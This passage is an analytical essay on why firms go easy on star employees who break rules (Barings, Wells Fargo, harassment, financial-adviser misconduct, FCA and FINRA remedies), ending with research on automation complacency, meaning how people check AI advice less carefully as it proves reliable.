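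In December 2015 the lead independent director and the head of the board's risk committee suggested that Stumpf dismiss Tolstedt. He hesitated, and responsibility for the decision passed to Sloan, who wanted to give her a chance to change. The following July, Sloan told her that she would no longer run the Community Bank, and they agreed that she would retire. The board did not strip her of $19 million in unvested shares until after the bank's settlements with regulators that September. In April 2017 it decided that there had been cause to dismiss her, so she also lost stock options worth $47.3 million.

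Meanwhile, the bank had been dismissing about twenty ordinary employees a week for breaking rules. This shows that the bank readily dismissed people it could replace and was slow to ask who had created the pressure. The directors criticized it for blaming individual employees without examining what had led them to cheat. The contrast with Tolstedt doesn't show different treatment for the same offence, because nobody accused her of opening false accounts herself.

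A more basic objection is that Wells Fargo deferred to everyone who ran a division. Its managers had a motto, "run it like you own it", and business heads rarely challenged one another. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) counts twenty-three uses of "decentralized" and its variants in the directors' report. It argues that, in practice, the bank let the same people run each business and oversee its risks. On this view, a less admired executive in Tolstedt's job would have had the same freedom.

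That probably explains much of the missing scrutiny. It explains less well why Stumpf was reluctant to remove her after two senior directors had suggested it, or why he called her the best banker in America while describing her faults to the board. Good results seem to have protected decentralization as well as her. Managers believed that it had helped the bank come through the 2008 financial crisis relatively unharmed, and Stumpf had championed it for years.

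### Harassment by valuable employees

A manager who has received a credible complaint that a leading employee gropes or threatens colleagues cannot easily plead, as a bank's managers can, that the business was complicated or the misconduct well hidden. Feldblum and Lipnic (2016), two members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, examined such cases after hearing from more than 30 witnesses. Their *Report of the Co-Chairs of the EEOC Select Task Force* lists "high value" employees, such as a law partner who brings in a lot of business or a world-famous researcher, among the risk factors for harassment. Senior managers may be reluctant to challenge such people, who may come to believe that the ordinary rules do not apply to them.

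In this account, managers knowingly tolerate the behavior, or at least would rather not know about it. But managers may also be unaware of it, because most victims don't tell them. Feldblum and Lipnic report that roughly three out of four people who experience harassment never talk to a supervisor, manager or union representative about it. Those who keep quiet fear that nobody will believe them or act on the complaint, or that they will face blame or retaliation.

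Each of those fears is likely to be stronger when the harasser is the firm's most valuable employee. If so, an expectation of lenient punishment makes the offence harder to detect. Suppose a harasser has four victims, and each independently has a one in four chance of telling a manager. There is a 32% chance that none of them does. If the harasser's importance halves each victim's chance of telling, that rises to 59%. The manager could then truthfully say there had been no complaints, even though the firm's reputation for protecting its stars had kept the victims silent.

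Feldblum and Lipnic's risk factors are their judgment, based on testimony and research, about where harassment is more likely. They do not measure how often employers protect valuable harassers, and they present the report as their own views rather than a consensus of their sixteen-member task force. The report is good evidence that informed people recognize the pattern, but the number of firms that fit it is unknown.

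### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Barings and Wells Fargo are famous because things went wrong, and such cases alone cannot show how risky it is to defer to stars. Public inquiries do not examine bosses who trusted a star and turned out to be right, and they do not usually examine firms that checked a star closely, found a small problem and dealt with it.

Inquiry reports on scandals don't show how common deference is at firms where nothing went wrong. Suppose 1% of firms suffer a scandal over a star, and managers had deferred to the star at 90% of those firms. If managers also defer at 80% of the other firms, a firm where managers defer has about a 1.1% chance of scandal, barely above the 1% for all firms. If they defer at only 20% of the other firms, that chance is about 4.3%. An investigator who read only the inquiry reports couldn't distinguish the two cases, because both would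 show deference at 90% of the firms with scandals.

Hindsight causes a separate problem. Once everyone knows that Leeson's profits were false, the even split between client money and bank money looks like an obvious clue. In January 1995 it was one oddity among the other things the treasury staff had to sort out that week, and most oddities in a busy office come from bad bookkeeping. Inquiries pick out the clues that turned out to matter and set them side by side, which nobody could do at the time.

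For that reason, the 1994 audit and Stumpf's performance reviews deserve more weight than anything a manager said afterwards. Bosses do tend to be generous in written reviews, and by May 2015 Stumpf was writing about a matter already in litigation, so he might have expected outsiders to read his email one day. But the people who wrote these documents could not have adjusted them to fit the outcome, because they didn't yet know it.

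After a collapse, witnesses have strong reasons to say that they trusted the star. The Barings directors who had failed to supervise Leeson risked a ban from running companies. Anyone who admitted knowing about his losses might have faced much worse, since the Singapore government asked its commercial crime department to look for grounds to prosecute. A guilty manager and an honest one would therefore both have said that Leeson fooled them. Statements that hurt the speaker, such as Tuckey's admission that the discussion of Leeson's profits had been very general, are more believable. Even these need care, because a public apology can be in an executive's interest. Stumpf was still trying to keep his job when he told Congress in September 2016 that he was "fully accountable" for the unethical sales.

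The investigators may also have interests. Four Wells Fargo directors oversaw the bank's inquiry and concluded, among other things, that managers had not given the board an accurate picture. The directors said they learned only through the September 2016 settlements that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations. An outside law firm did the work, and the documents may fully support the directors' conclusion. But it was also the most convenient conclusion for the board, whose members had to explain why they had not acted sooner.

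The record contains little testimony from the stars. Tolstedt gave no interview. The Chancellor told Parliament that Leeson had declined to co-operate with the British inquiry, which also lacked some of the documents it wanted (Hansard, 1995). Unless the star testifies, as Jett did, investigators have to reconstruct what the managers knew from documents and the managers' accounts.

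## Is leniency toward stars a bias or a sound calculation?

Keeping a star who has broken the rules can make financial sense if the star earns the firm much more than a replacement would and the firm could survive another offence. Managers easily misjudge both conditions, and a bonus can make leniency profitable for a manager even when it loses the firm money.

### The employer's choice as a formula

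An employer who cares only about money should keep an offender if

*V* > *p* × *C* + *W*

*V* is the extra profit the offender earns in a year compared with a replacement, *p* is the chance of another offence that year, and *C* is what such an offence would cost the firm on average. *W* covers wider costs, such as losing colleagues who don't want to work with the offender. The formula leaves out fairness to victims, and to less valuable employees whom the firm sacked for the same offence.

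Records of US financial advisers give rough values for *p* and *C*. About 0.6% of advisers receive a misconduct disclosure in a given year, and past offenders are about five times as likely to receive one, so *p* is about 3%. The mean settlement, *C*, is about $550,000, which makes the expected cost about $17,000 a year. If the offender earns the firm $40,000 a year more than a replacement would (an invented figure), the firm gains about $23,000 a year by keeping the offender, before any wider costs.

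The $17,000 estimate may be too high. A replacement might also offend, at an expected cost of about $3,300 a year, so firing the offender avoids only about $13,000. Egan and colleagues also found settlement amounts for only 46% of misconduct disclosures. If the rest cost the firm nothing, the average offence costs about $250,000 and the expected cost falls to under $8,000.

But the 3% average includes people whose offences are many years old, while a manager usually has to decide soon after an offence, when the risk is much higher.

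| Time since the offence | Chance of another disclosure that year | Expected cost at the mean settlement ($550,000) | Expected cost at the median settlement ($40,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average past offender | 3% | $16,500 | $1,200 |
| First year | 11% | $60,500 | $4,400 |
| Fifth year | about 4% | $22,000 | $1,600 |
| Ninth year | 1.5% | $8,250 | $600 |

In the first year, the expected cost of keeping the adviser exceeds the hypothetical $40,000 advantage. Keeping the adviser could still be profitable over a longer period, because the risk falls while the extra profit continues.

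Egan's team did a similar calculation. They multiplied the extra first-year risk, 10 percentage points, by $550,000 to get $55,000. They compared this with revenue, where offenders who kept their jobs brought in $52,000 a year more than those who lost them. Because the two amounts are close, they call the average firm "somewhat profit maximizing", though they warn that the calculation relies on averages.

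That warning matters because a firm that maximizes profit should keep every offender who is worth more than the expected cost, including those who are only just worth it. The average offender it keeps should then be worth clearly more than the cost. The $52,000 is also revenue, from which the firm still has to pay the adviser, and it comes from comparing two groups of offenders rather than an offender with a replacement.

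Managers may overestimate *V* if they assume that a fired star will take every client. Gurun and colleagues estimate that about 40% of client assets follow a departing adviser. At that rate, a firm that fires an adviser who brings in $2 million a year might lose about $800,000 of that revenue. The 40% is an average, though, and a star's clients may be unusually loyal.

### Why typical experience misleads

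The mean settlement is nearly fourteen times the median because a few settlements are enormous. A manager who has dealt with a handful of complaints has probably seen sums closer to the $40,000 median than to the $550,000 mean, and may reasonably think of misconduct as a minor expense.

Fitting a lognormal curve, which is often used for sums of money that vary widely, to the median and mean settlement gives a rough idea of how misleading this experience can be. On that curve, only about one settlement in eight is larger than the mean, but those settlements account for about 87% of the money paid. A manager who has seen five settlements has about a 51% chance of having seen none above the mean. The real settlements have a standard deviation of $9.3 million, compared with $7.6 million for the curve, so the largest ones probably matter even more.

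A manager who uses the median would estimate the yearly cost of an average past offender at $1,200 instead of about $17,000. This mistake changes the decision for employees worth between $1,200 and $17,000 more than a replacement, but not for those worth no more than a replacement, because even $1,200 is reason enough to let them go. Underestimating rare losses can therefore favour better performers even if the halo effect does not influence the manager and the manager has no personal stake.

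### Costs beyond the next settlement

Settlements don't capture all of clients' losses, because clients who never notice the misconduct, or notice but don't complain, receive nothing. If firms compensate only a third of the harm, the adviser in the example causes about $50,000 of expected harm a year, of which the firm pays only $17,000. The firm therefore gains by keeping the adviser for the $40,000 of extra profit, even though the total harm is greater than that profit.

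Clients don't seem to get lower fees in return. When firms joined the Broker Protocol, fees and misconduct both rose. In a small sample of these firms, Gurun's team found fees about 13% higher in the second year and about 18% higher after three years. The firms may have raised fees to offset the risk of losing advisers and their clients, so the increase doesn't show that leniency itself made advice more expensive.

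The firm does bear the cost when clean colleagues leave. In Gelman and Shoham's figures, misconduct at a firm is associated with about one extra departure a year in an office of 40 clean advisers. Suppose each of those advisers brings in $600,000 a year, the firm keeps 30% of that as profit, and a departing adviser takes 40% of the clients. One departure then costs the firm $72,000 a year, more than the offender's whole advantage. Firing the offender would prevent only part of this loss, because some clean advisers leave even after the offender has gone.

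A star's misconduct may drive away more colleagues than a junior employee's. Gelman and Shoham found that clean advisers were more likely to leave after misconduct by colleagues with longer-than-usual tenure, but found no statistically reliable effect for misconduct by newer colleagues. They suggest that more clients hear about misconduct by a senior adviser. More clients probably hear about misconduct by a famous adviser, too.

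Besides the precedent that a light punishment sets, the offender can be a bad influence on co-workers. In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) studied mergers of advisory firms, which gave advisers new co-workers they hadn't chosen. Advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if they met a new co-worker with a history of misconduct. Each case led on average to another 0.59 cases, which would raise the $17,000 in the example to about $26,000. The researchers write in an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership that honest employees rarely improve a dishonest colleague. A firm therefore can't rely on honest co-workers to reform a star. If it fires the star, however, a competitor may hire them and expose its own employees to the same influence.

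Expected costs are a poor guide when a single loss could destroy the firm. Even if the profit that Nick Leeson reported for 1994 had been real, Barings would have needed 29 such years to cover the loss that ruined it. The trading would have been profitable on average if the yearly chance of such a loss was below about 3.4%. But even at 2%, the bank would have had a one-in-three chance of collapsing within twenty years, after which it could not earn the money back. There was also an 82% chance that the first ten years would pass without a disaster, so the bank would probably have had little warning from experience.

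### Toxic workers and superstars

In less glamorous jobs, keeping a productive offender may easily cost a firm more than it gains. *Toxic Workers* (Housman and Minor, 2015) studied 58,542 hourly workers in customer care, sales and other frontline services at eleven firms. About one in twenty were toxic by the paper's definition, meaning their employer had fired them for serious misconduct such as fraud, sexual harassment or violence.

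Toxic workers completed tasks faster than other workers, but their work tended to be lower in quality. In the Harvard Gazette's *Beware of those toxic co-workers* (2015), Minor suggests that managers may overlook toxic behavior because these workers meet their productivity targets. A manager who looked only at speed would have had a reason to keep them.

Housman and Minor compared the value of hiring a superstar instead of an average worker with the value of hiring an average worker instead of a toxic one.

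| Hiring decision | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| A worker in the top 25% for output | $1,951 |
| A worker in the top 10% | $3,251 |
| A worker in the top 5% | $3,875 |
| A worker in the top 1% | $5,303 |
| An average worker instead of a toxic one | $12,489 |

A superstar saves the firm money because it needs fewer other workers to do the same work. The estimated saving is probably too high, since better workers often earn more. The $12,489 is the cost of replacing colleagues who leave because of the toxic worker, and it excludes lawsuits, regulatory penalties and lower morale.

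Whether to keep a superstar who is also toxic is a different choice, but the same figures suggest that replacing that person with an average, well-behaved worker would lose $5,303 and save $12,489, for a net gain of about $7,200. The gain would be smaller if some colleagues had already left, because firing the superstar wouldn't bring them back.

This result probably doesn't apply to a star trader or law partner, whose extra value could be hundreds of times greater than $5,303. The study would also have counted protected stars as non-toxic. If firms kept some fast workers who had committed the same offences, fast workers may commit more misconduct than the study suggests.

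Housman and Minor also advise against hiring overconfident applicants, whom they identified by comparing the computer skills applicants claimed with their test results. Once hired, these applicants worked faster but were more likely to be fired for misconduct. Housman and Minor estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in confidence saves $122 in wages but adds $1,327 in expected turnover costs.

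The second figure appears to be a mistake. It equals 10.6% of $12,489, but 10.6% is the proportional increase in a risk that started at 4.5%. The risk therefore rises by about half a percentage point, which adds about $60 to the expected cost. On these figures, the confident applicant is worth hiring despite the slightly higher risk, unless the costs the paper leaves out are large.

### When leniency pays the manager but not the firm

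A manager who decides whether to keep a star usually gets a small share of the profit and bears an even smaller share of a large loss. Suppose a star earns the firm an extra $100,000 a year but has a 5% chance each year of causing a $3 million loss. The expected loss is $150,000 a year, so keeping the star costs the firm $50,000 a year on average.

Now suppose the manager receives 10% of the extra profit as a bonus, or $10,000 a year. If the loss happens, the manager will lose their job, which will cost them $100,000. A 5% chance of that costs the manager $5,000 a year on average. The manager therefore gains about $5,000 a year from a decision that costs the firm $50,000.

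The conflict is worse when a manager stays in the job only a short time. The loss has an 86% chance of not happening within three years, and by then the manager may have moved on with a good record and left the risk to a successor. The manager may not notice any conflict, because people can sincerely believe a low estimate of *p* when it benefits them.

Managers can also be too harsh for selfish reasons. A manager who earns no bonus from the star's work but would take the blame for a second offence may fire someone the firm would do better to keep.

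### When good results are evidence of good conduct

When a manager doesn't know whether an employee is cheating, good results count in the employee's favour only if honest people are more likely than cheats to achieve them. Suppose 100 of a firm's 1,000 employees cheat, and good results depend on clients' trust, which cheats tend to lose. If 30% of the honest employees and 15% of the cheats do well, the successful group contains 270 honest people and 15 cheats. A successful employee then has a 15 in 285 chance of being a cheat, or about 5%, which is about half the 10% rate across the firm.

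The table repeats the calculation for results that cheating makes easier to achieve.

| Type of result | Honest employees who achieve it | Cheats who achieve it | Chance that an achiever is a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and dependent on trust | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Good, and easier to achieve by cheating | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Nearly impossible to achieve honestly | 1% | 20% | 69% |

When misconduct produces the results, greater success is a reason for greater suspicion. The profits that Jett and Leeson reported belong in the last row, because even a skilled honest trader was very unlikely to have earned so much from the same kinds of trading. Good qualities do go together to some extent, but that is little help when a dishonest person can fake the evidence for one of them.

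Financial advisers fall between the first two rows. Egan and colleagues found that more productive advisers had slightly more misconduct. Advisers with twice the client assets were about 0.04 percentage points more likely to have a misconduct disclosure in a given year, a small difference compared with the usual rate of 0.6%. Managing more money is therefore almost no evidence for or against an adviser's honesty.

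However, public recognition may improve conduct. *Third-Party Quality Certification in the Market for Financial Advice* (Gerken and Momeni, 2026) found that advisers were less likely to commit misconduct after *Barron's* named them among the top advisers, perhaps because they had more reputation to lose. This is compatible with Honda's finding that ranked advisers have more customer disputes than unranked ones, since people who take more risks could still become more careful once they are famous. But clients may also be slower to suspect a celebrated adviser, which would reduce recorded misconduct without improving conduct.

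### How to tell bias from calculation

If leniency is a calculation, employers should become more lenient when firing an offender becomes more expensive. Gurun and colleagues found weaker discipline after firms joined the Broker Protocol, which fits this prediction, although quicker rehiring of fired advisers could also explain the finding.

Employers acting on calculation should also take into account the size of an offence, if a large one suggests that the next will be large too. Egan and colleagues found that advisers were more likely to leave after more expensive settlements, and took this as a sign that firms consider the offence carefully. But the effect is quite weak. They estimated that an adviser whose offence cost $550,000 was only about 2.6 percentage points more likely to leave than one whose offence cost $40,000, in a group where about 27% left. Firms therefore either gave little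 weight to the amount or thought it did little to predict future costs.

How closely a firm monitors a star after a light punishment may be better evidence of its motives. A firm can have sound reasons to keep a risky star, but it seldom has sound reasons to watch that star less than other people. If an adviser has an 11% chance of offending again, the firm has more to gain from checking that adviser than from checking almost anyone else. A firm that keeps the star and tightens its checks is probably calculating, while one that leaves its checks unchanged is more likely to be influenced by a halo effect or to prefer not knowing. Some firms might have a cynical reason to avoid looking, if they would have to report another offence once they found it.

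Researchers could also test the two explanations on stars whose output has fallen for good. *V* depends on future profits, so a calculating employer should stop protecting these stars, but a halo could last much longer. A study could compare how managers punish a former star and a colleague who now performs equally well but was never a star. If the former star still gets a lighter penalty, calculation is an unlikely reason, though gratitude for past work might explain the leniency as well as a halo does.

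The most direct test would measure managers' beliefs and decisions separately. Researchers could give managers real past cases and ask them to estimate the chance of a second offence, then say whether they would keep the offender. Only half the managers would see the offenders' sales figures. If the figures lowered the estimates by more than the offenders' later records justified, the managers would be biased. If the estimates stayed accurate but managers still chose to keep the high earners, their leniency would be a calculation. The cases would have to come from firms that checked everyone equally, because a star whom nobody checks will appear to reoffend less often.

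## What makes organizations treat stars like everyone else?

The right remedy depends on why a manager is lenient. If the manager sincerely overrates a star, the firm may get a better judgment by asking the manager to explain it or by withholding the star's sales figures. But a manager who knows about the misconduct and wants the revenue will probably keep protecting the star until someone else makes the decision or doing so harms the manager's own interests. Most of the evidence for these remedies is indirect, and little of it concerns stars.

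| Remedy | Stage | Works against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning overseers that they must explain their judgments | Mainly scrutiny | Misjudgment | Mixed, from small experiments |
| Hiding results from whoever judges the conduct | Sanction | Both | Suggestive, from related experiments |
| Fixing penalties in advance | Sanction | Both, if managers comply | Discouraging |
| Moving the decision outside the star's revenue line | Sanction | Knowing tolerance | Indirect |
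| Cutting supervisors' pay | Both | Knowing tolerance | Mostly reasoning about incentives |
| Making records follow offenders to new employers | Both, at the next employer | Knowing tolerance | Counts that show no clear effect |
| Extra obligations for firms with many offenders | Both | Knowing tolerance | Few known cases |

### Explaining a judgment

The most encouraging result comes from *Interpersonal Affect, Accountability and Experience in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments*, an experiment with 140 auditors ranging from junior staff to partners. Each watched a video of a client's finance chief, who was either pleasant and considerate or rude and abrasive in the opening scene. All the auditors then saw the same interview, which contained seven clues pointing to a moderate risk of fraud.

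The auditors then rated the likelihood of fraud from 1 to 11. All of them had to explain their rating in writing, but only half knew this before they saw the case. The researchers counted auditors as experienced if they had ever been directly involved in judging the risk of fraud.

| | Pleasant client | Rude client | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced, no warning | 7.16 | 8.33 | 1.17 |
| Inexperienced, warned | 6.65 | 8.42 | 1.77 |
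| Experienced, no warning | 7.22 | 8.23 | 1.01 |
| Experienced, warned | 8.07 | 8.07 | 0.00 |

Experienced auditors who received the warning were more suspicious of the pleasant client than those who didn't, and about equally suspicious of the rude one. A firm would want a star's manager to change in the same way. The warning didn't help inexperienced auditors, perhaps because thinking harder helps only people who know which evidence matters.

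The result is uncertain, though, because the experienced groups had only 13 to 18 members each. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 2.4 points for the reduction in the gap, so the warning may have had no effect. Wang's smaller test of accountability found no significant effect. The experiment also varied charm, and a good sales record may be harder to disregard than charm.

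The experienced auditors who weren't warned that they would have to explain their judgements also wrote explanations, and they still favoured the pleasant client by a point. If the effect is real, it depends on people knowing before they look at the evidence that they will have to explain their judgement. This bears on the common complaint that such checks turn into paperwork, because a form that a manager fills in after deciding will mostly collect reasons for the decision.

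Who reads the explanation also matters, because a boss whose own bonus depends on the star is likely to be sympathetic. A manager who is knowingly protecting the star can also invent a reason, although signing it makes it harder to claim ignorance later.

### Hiding the results

After giving their ratings, the auditors assessed ten more statements by the finance chief. Inexperienced auditors who had met the rude version of him found the statements about the company's managers more suspicious, including one about whether their accounting was aggressive. His manner had little effect on how they read statements about other matters, such as competition in the industry. Their dislike seems to have affected mainly their judgments about people. Moody's finding that questions about specific behaviour produce about half as much bias as overall evaluations is consistent with this.

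A disciplinary panel should do better with a narrow question, such as whether an employee charged jewellery to the company, than with a broad one about the employee's integrity. It should do better still if someone removes the employee's name and sales figures from the file, because reviewers who don't know whose case they are reading can't be swayed by admiration for a star or the wish to protect a bonus. In a small firm, however, reviewers will often guess who the employee is.

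The people who decide whom to check should see performance results. The profits that Jett and Leeson reported were among the best clues that something was wrong, and an auditor who never saw them would have had less reason to look. The people who set penalties need the offender's disciplinary record but usually not the results, so they can be given the record without the revenue figures.

### Fixed penalties

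In Bellizzi and Hasty's experiments, a policy that set the punishment in advance did not remove managers' leniency toward stars. Even when such a policy is enforced, a manager who can't soften the penalty can still avoid finding the offence.

Suppose a manager catches half of a star's breaches and punishes half of those, so that 25% of breaches lead to punishment. If the firm makes punishment automatic and the manager responds by checking half as carefully, the firm catches 25% of breaches and punishes all of them, so the overall rate is still 25%. The star's file also looks cleaner than before because the firm catches fewer breaches.

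A harsh automatic penalty makes people more likely to ignore a star's misconduct. A manager or colleague who would report a padded expense claim if the result were a warning may overlook it if the result is dismissal. In their EEOC report on harassment, Feldblum and Lipnic call for consequences that are "meaningful, appropriate, and proportional". A firm could set a normal range of penalties for each offence and require managers to get approval from someone outside the department before going below it. That would keep some flexibility and make special treatment for a star visible.

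### Taking the decision away from the star's boss

Many firms have no separate body to make such decisions. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, surveyed wholesale banks, brokers and insurance businesses about non-financial misconduct, which includes bullying, harassment and discrimination. The FCA's *Culture and non-financial misconduct survey findings* reports that 33% of the 984 firms that responded had no formal structure or committee for deciding outcomes, and 38% said that no board or board committee received information about such cases. Many of these firms were small, and very small firms have little use for a committee, but the FCA thought that large firms could be falling short as well.

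The survey did not compare outcomes between firms with and without committees, or between stars and other employees, so it can't show that committees help. The argument for them is that self-interest probably causes much of the leniency. A committee removes that motive only if its members don't share in the star's revenue. At Barings, where about half of the profits went into the bonus pool, a panel of executives from other departments might have been nearly as reluctant to lose Leeson as his own bosses were.

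Outsiders may also judge stars too harshly, as the participants in Fragale's studies did with high-status wrongdoers. Moving the decision to an outside panel could therefore replace leniency with severity unless the panel also judges the case without knowing the star's name.

An independent committee can act only on cases that reach it. Firms in the FCA survey learned of about half of the incidents through grievances and similar formal complaints, while insurance firms detected only 1% through monitoring and surveillance. If complaints go to the star's boss, the committee may never hear of them, so the firm also needs a complaint route that bypasses the boss.

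### Making leniency cost the supervisor something

Feldblum and Lipnic want systems that hold employees accountable "at all levels, across all positions", which would cover the law partner or famous researcher they call "high value". They also recommend rewarding those responsible for preventing or responding to harassment when they do it well, and penalizing them when they don't. They doubt that training alone will do much, and think much of the training of the previous 30 years failed to prevent harassment because it focused on avoiding legal liability. They formed these judgments after hearing from experts, and don't report a measured effect on how employers treat valuable harassers.

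A penalty would have to be large to change a manager's decision to keep a risky star. The manager in the earlier example gains $5,000 a year on average by keeping a star who has a 5% chance each year of causing a disaster. To cancel that gain, the firm would have to take another $100,000 from the manager after a disaster, or ten years of the bonus that the star brings in. It would also need a way to recover the money from a manager who had already left.

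Financial firms seldom cut even the offender's pay, so they seem unlikely to cut the supervisor's. A&O Shearman's *The FCA's non-financial misconduct survey* reports that firms cut the offender's unpaid bonus in 7% of incidents.

Cutting a supervisor's pay whenever an employee offends could also discourage reporting, because a supervisor who discovers an offence would lose money by disclosing it. Penalizing the supervisor for ignoring warning signs or failing to act would be safer.

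On 1 September 2026, a Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rule on serious bullying, harassment and violence against colleagues came into force for UK financial firms other than banks, which already had similar rules. Morgan Lewis' *Tackling Non-Financial Misconduct in the Workplace* (2026) explains that a manager may breach the FCA's conduct rules by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harassment, but not if the manager acted reasonably. Deliberately ignoring misconduct can count as a lack of integrity, so a manager who avoids finding out about a star's behaviour is at some risk.

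This is in tension with moving decisions away from the boss. When the regulator judges whether a manager acted reasonably, it considers limits on the manager's power, such as a personnel department that handles all allegations. The more completely a firm takes discipline out of a manager's hands, the more easily the manager can say that someone else was responsible for dealing with the star.

The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effects, and it doesn't apply to earlier conduct. The FCA's guidance page, *Non-financial misconduct in financial services*, also says that firms need not recheck whether they judged past breaches correctly, so a firm that let a star off in 2024 doesn't have to revisit that decision.

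### UK references that follow the offender

A reliable record of misconduct makes a star less attractive to rival firms, so a firm that dismisses the star has less reason to fear losing clients to a rival. The record also lets a new employer watch the star more closely from the start.

UK financial firms must exchange regulatory references when they fill certain posts. In March 2017 the FCA extended the period these references cover from five years to six, introduced a standard template, and required firms to update a reference if they learned important new information, according to the RPC's *Strengthening accountability in banking and insurance regulatory reference final rules*. The FCA handbook sets no time limit on including serious misconduct in a reference.

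The FCA revised the system again in April 2026. Under its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), firms should normally send a reference within four weeks instead of six. If someone leaves during an investigation, the former employer should consider disclosing the suspected misconduct if it has reasonable grounds to believe the misconduct happened. This makes it harder for a star to escape a bad reference by resigning early, although some firms worried that passing on unproven allegations could be unfair.

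The system still relies on the former employer, which may have been lenient. If that firm took no disciplinary action over a breach of a conduct rule, it may leave the breach out when it reasonably considers it irrelevant to the employee's fitness for the new job. A manager who decided that a star's offence was trivial may well decide that it is irrelevant too, so the new employer might not be warned.

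The available figures don't show whether references change hiring. In the FCA survey, the number of references that mentioned non-financial misconduct rose from 16 in 2021 to 43 in 2023, while the number of people hired despite such a reference fell from 10 to 5. That fall could easily be chance, and the two counts may not describe the same group of people, so it is weak evidence that employers became more cautious. Reported incidents also rose over the period, which would produce more bad references even if former employers were no more candid.

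Evidence from the US suggests that disclosure has limited effect. Anyone can look up a financial adviser's misconduct on BrokerCheck, yet Egan and colleagues found that 44% of the offenders who left their firm had joined another within a year.

### US rules for firms and advisers with a record

FINRA expects firms to consider heightened supervision for advisers with a history of misconduct, which means watching them more closely than other staff. That makes sense because recent offenders often get into trouble again. But the firm doing the supervising also profits from the adviser, and a star who has never been caught has no history to prompt closer supervision.

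FINRA can also put pressure on a whole firm. Each year, under Rule 4111, it divides the number of events such as settled customer claims and pending investigations by the number of people registered with the firm. Firms whose rates are too high for their size may have to set money aside in a restricted account or accept limits on their business. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34* (2021) compares the process to a funnel because many firms enter the review and few end up with obligations.

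FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* (2026) shows the rule applied to a small New York brokerage. The firm had ten registered people and three resolved customer claims, one against Clifford Reid and two against Edward Rudiger, for a rate of 0.30. The limit for a firm of its size was 0.20. It also had four pending matters from an investigation into its sales practices, for a rate of 0.40 against a limit of 0.10.

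A firm that meets the criteria for the first time gets one chance to escape by cutting staff. Parting with Rudiger alone would have been enough, because it would have left one resolved claim among nine people, a rate of 0.11. The firm, which bore his name, declined to cut anyone. Other firms could keep a star and dismiss their least productive offenders instead, as long as the numbers fell far enough.

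In February 2026 FINRA ordered the firm to deposit $133,000. Such deposits are supposed to be large enough to change a firm's behaviour without putting it out of business. The firm had lost money in 2025 and faced about $6 million in customer claims, and it stopped operating in April. FINRA expelled it in June for churning, or trading excessively in customers' accounts to earn commissions (Kelly, 2026, *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning*). The case therefore can't show whether a deposit makes a firm stricter with its offenders.

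The firm argued that two of the three claims were nuisance cases that it settled to avoid legal costs. FINRA replied that any settlement of $15,000 or more counts, whatever the reason. A fixed threshold prevents favouritism by the regulator, but it can be unfair to a firm that paid to end a weak claim, and it gives firms a reason to settle for just under $15,000.

The rule uses rates, so it is poorly suited to a single star at a large firm. At a firm with 500 people, the limit for resolved claims is 0.10 per person, or 50 claims. A star adviser with three settlements would add 0.006.

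It is unclear how often FINRA has used the rule. Restricted firms were supposed to carry a label on BrokerCheck from June 2023, but Rozen reports in *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* that a consultancy searched the records of nearly 3,400 active firms and found no such labels. FINRA said the evaluation it began that June was still under way and declined to say whether it had restricted any firms.

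## Do people check an AI system less as its record improves?

People who review an AI system's work put in less effort when they think it is reliable, and they miss many of its errors. It is less certain that a better record makes them miss a larger share of the errors, because few experiments have varied the record and counted how many errors people missed. Researchers call it automation complacency when people check an automated system less carefully because it has usually been right.

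### Cockpit gauges and job applications

The best-known early evidence comes from aviation research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges and corrected most faults. The share of faults it caught stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the faults it missed. The difference disappeared when monitoring the gauges was the only task, so participants had probably been focusing on the steering and the fuel.

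An experiment with 24 people on the same simulator suggests that a routine's consistency affects how closely people check it more than its quality does. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave some of the steady group a routine that caught 14 of every 16 faults and others one that caught 9. The two subgroups did not differ significantly in how well they spotted the faults their routine missed. With so few people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, people using the worse routine became less alert even though they knew it was unreliable, so a poor record doesn't guarantee that people stay alert.

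In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School directly varied the accuracy of an AI adviser. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so each decision was either right or wrong. Some recruiters had no AI adviser, while others had one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or nearly always. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their adviser was and paid a bonus for correct decisions.

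| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |

Recruiters with the better AI spent much less time on each application than those with the worse one, but about as much as those working alone. The worse AI seems to have made people work harder, perhaps because they had to weigh advice they didn't trust. The difference in correct decisions between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance, and the difference in the confidence-weighted score is borderline statistically significant.

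Dell'Acqua concludes that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions by the person using it. But a recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time, 11 points more than the recruiters who combined its advice with their own judgment. Those recruiters erred by overruling good advice at least as much as by following bad advice. Dell'Acqua's estimates also show that recruiters with the better AI made slightly better decisions than recruiters with no AI, although a popular book by Ethan Mollick, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, says they made worse ones.

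### What users let coding agents do

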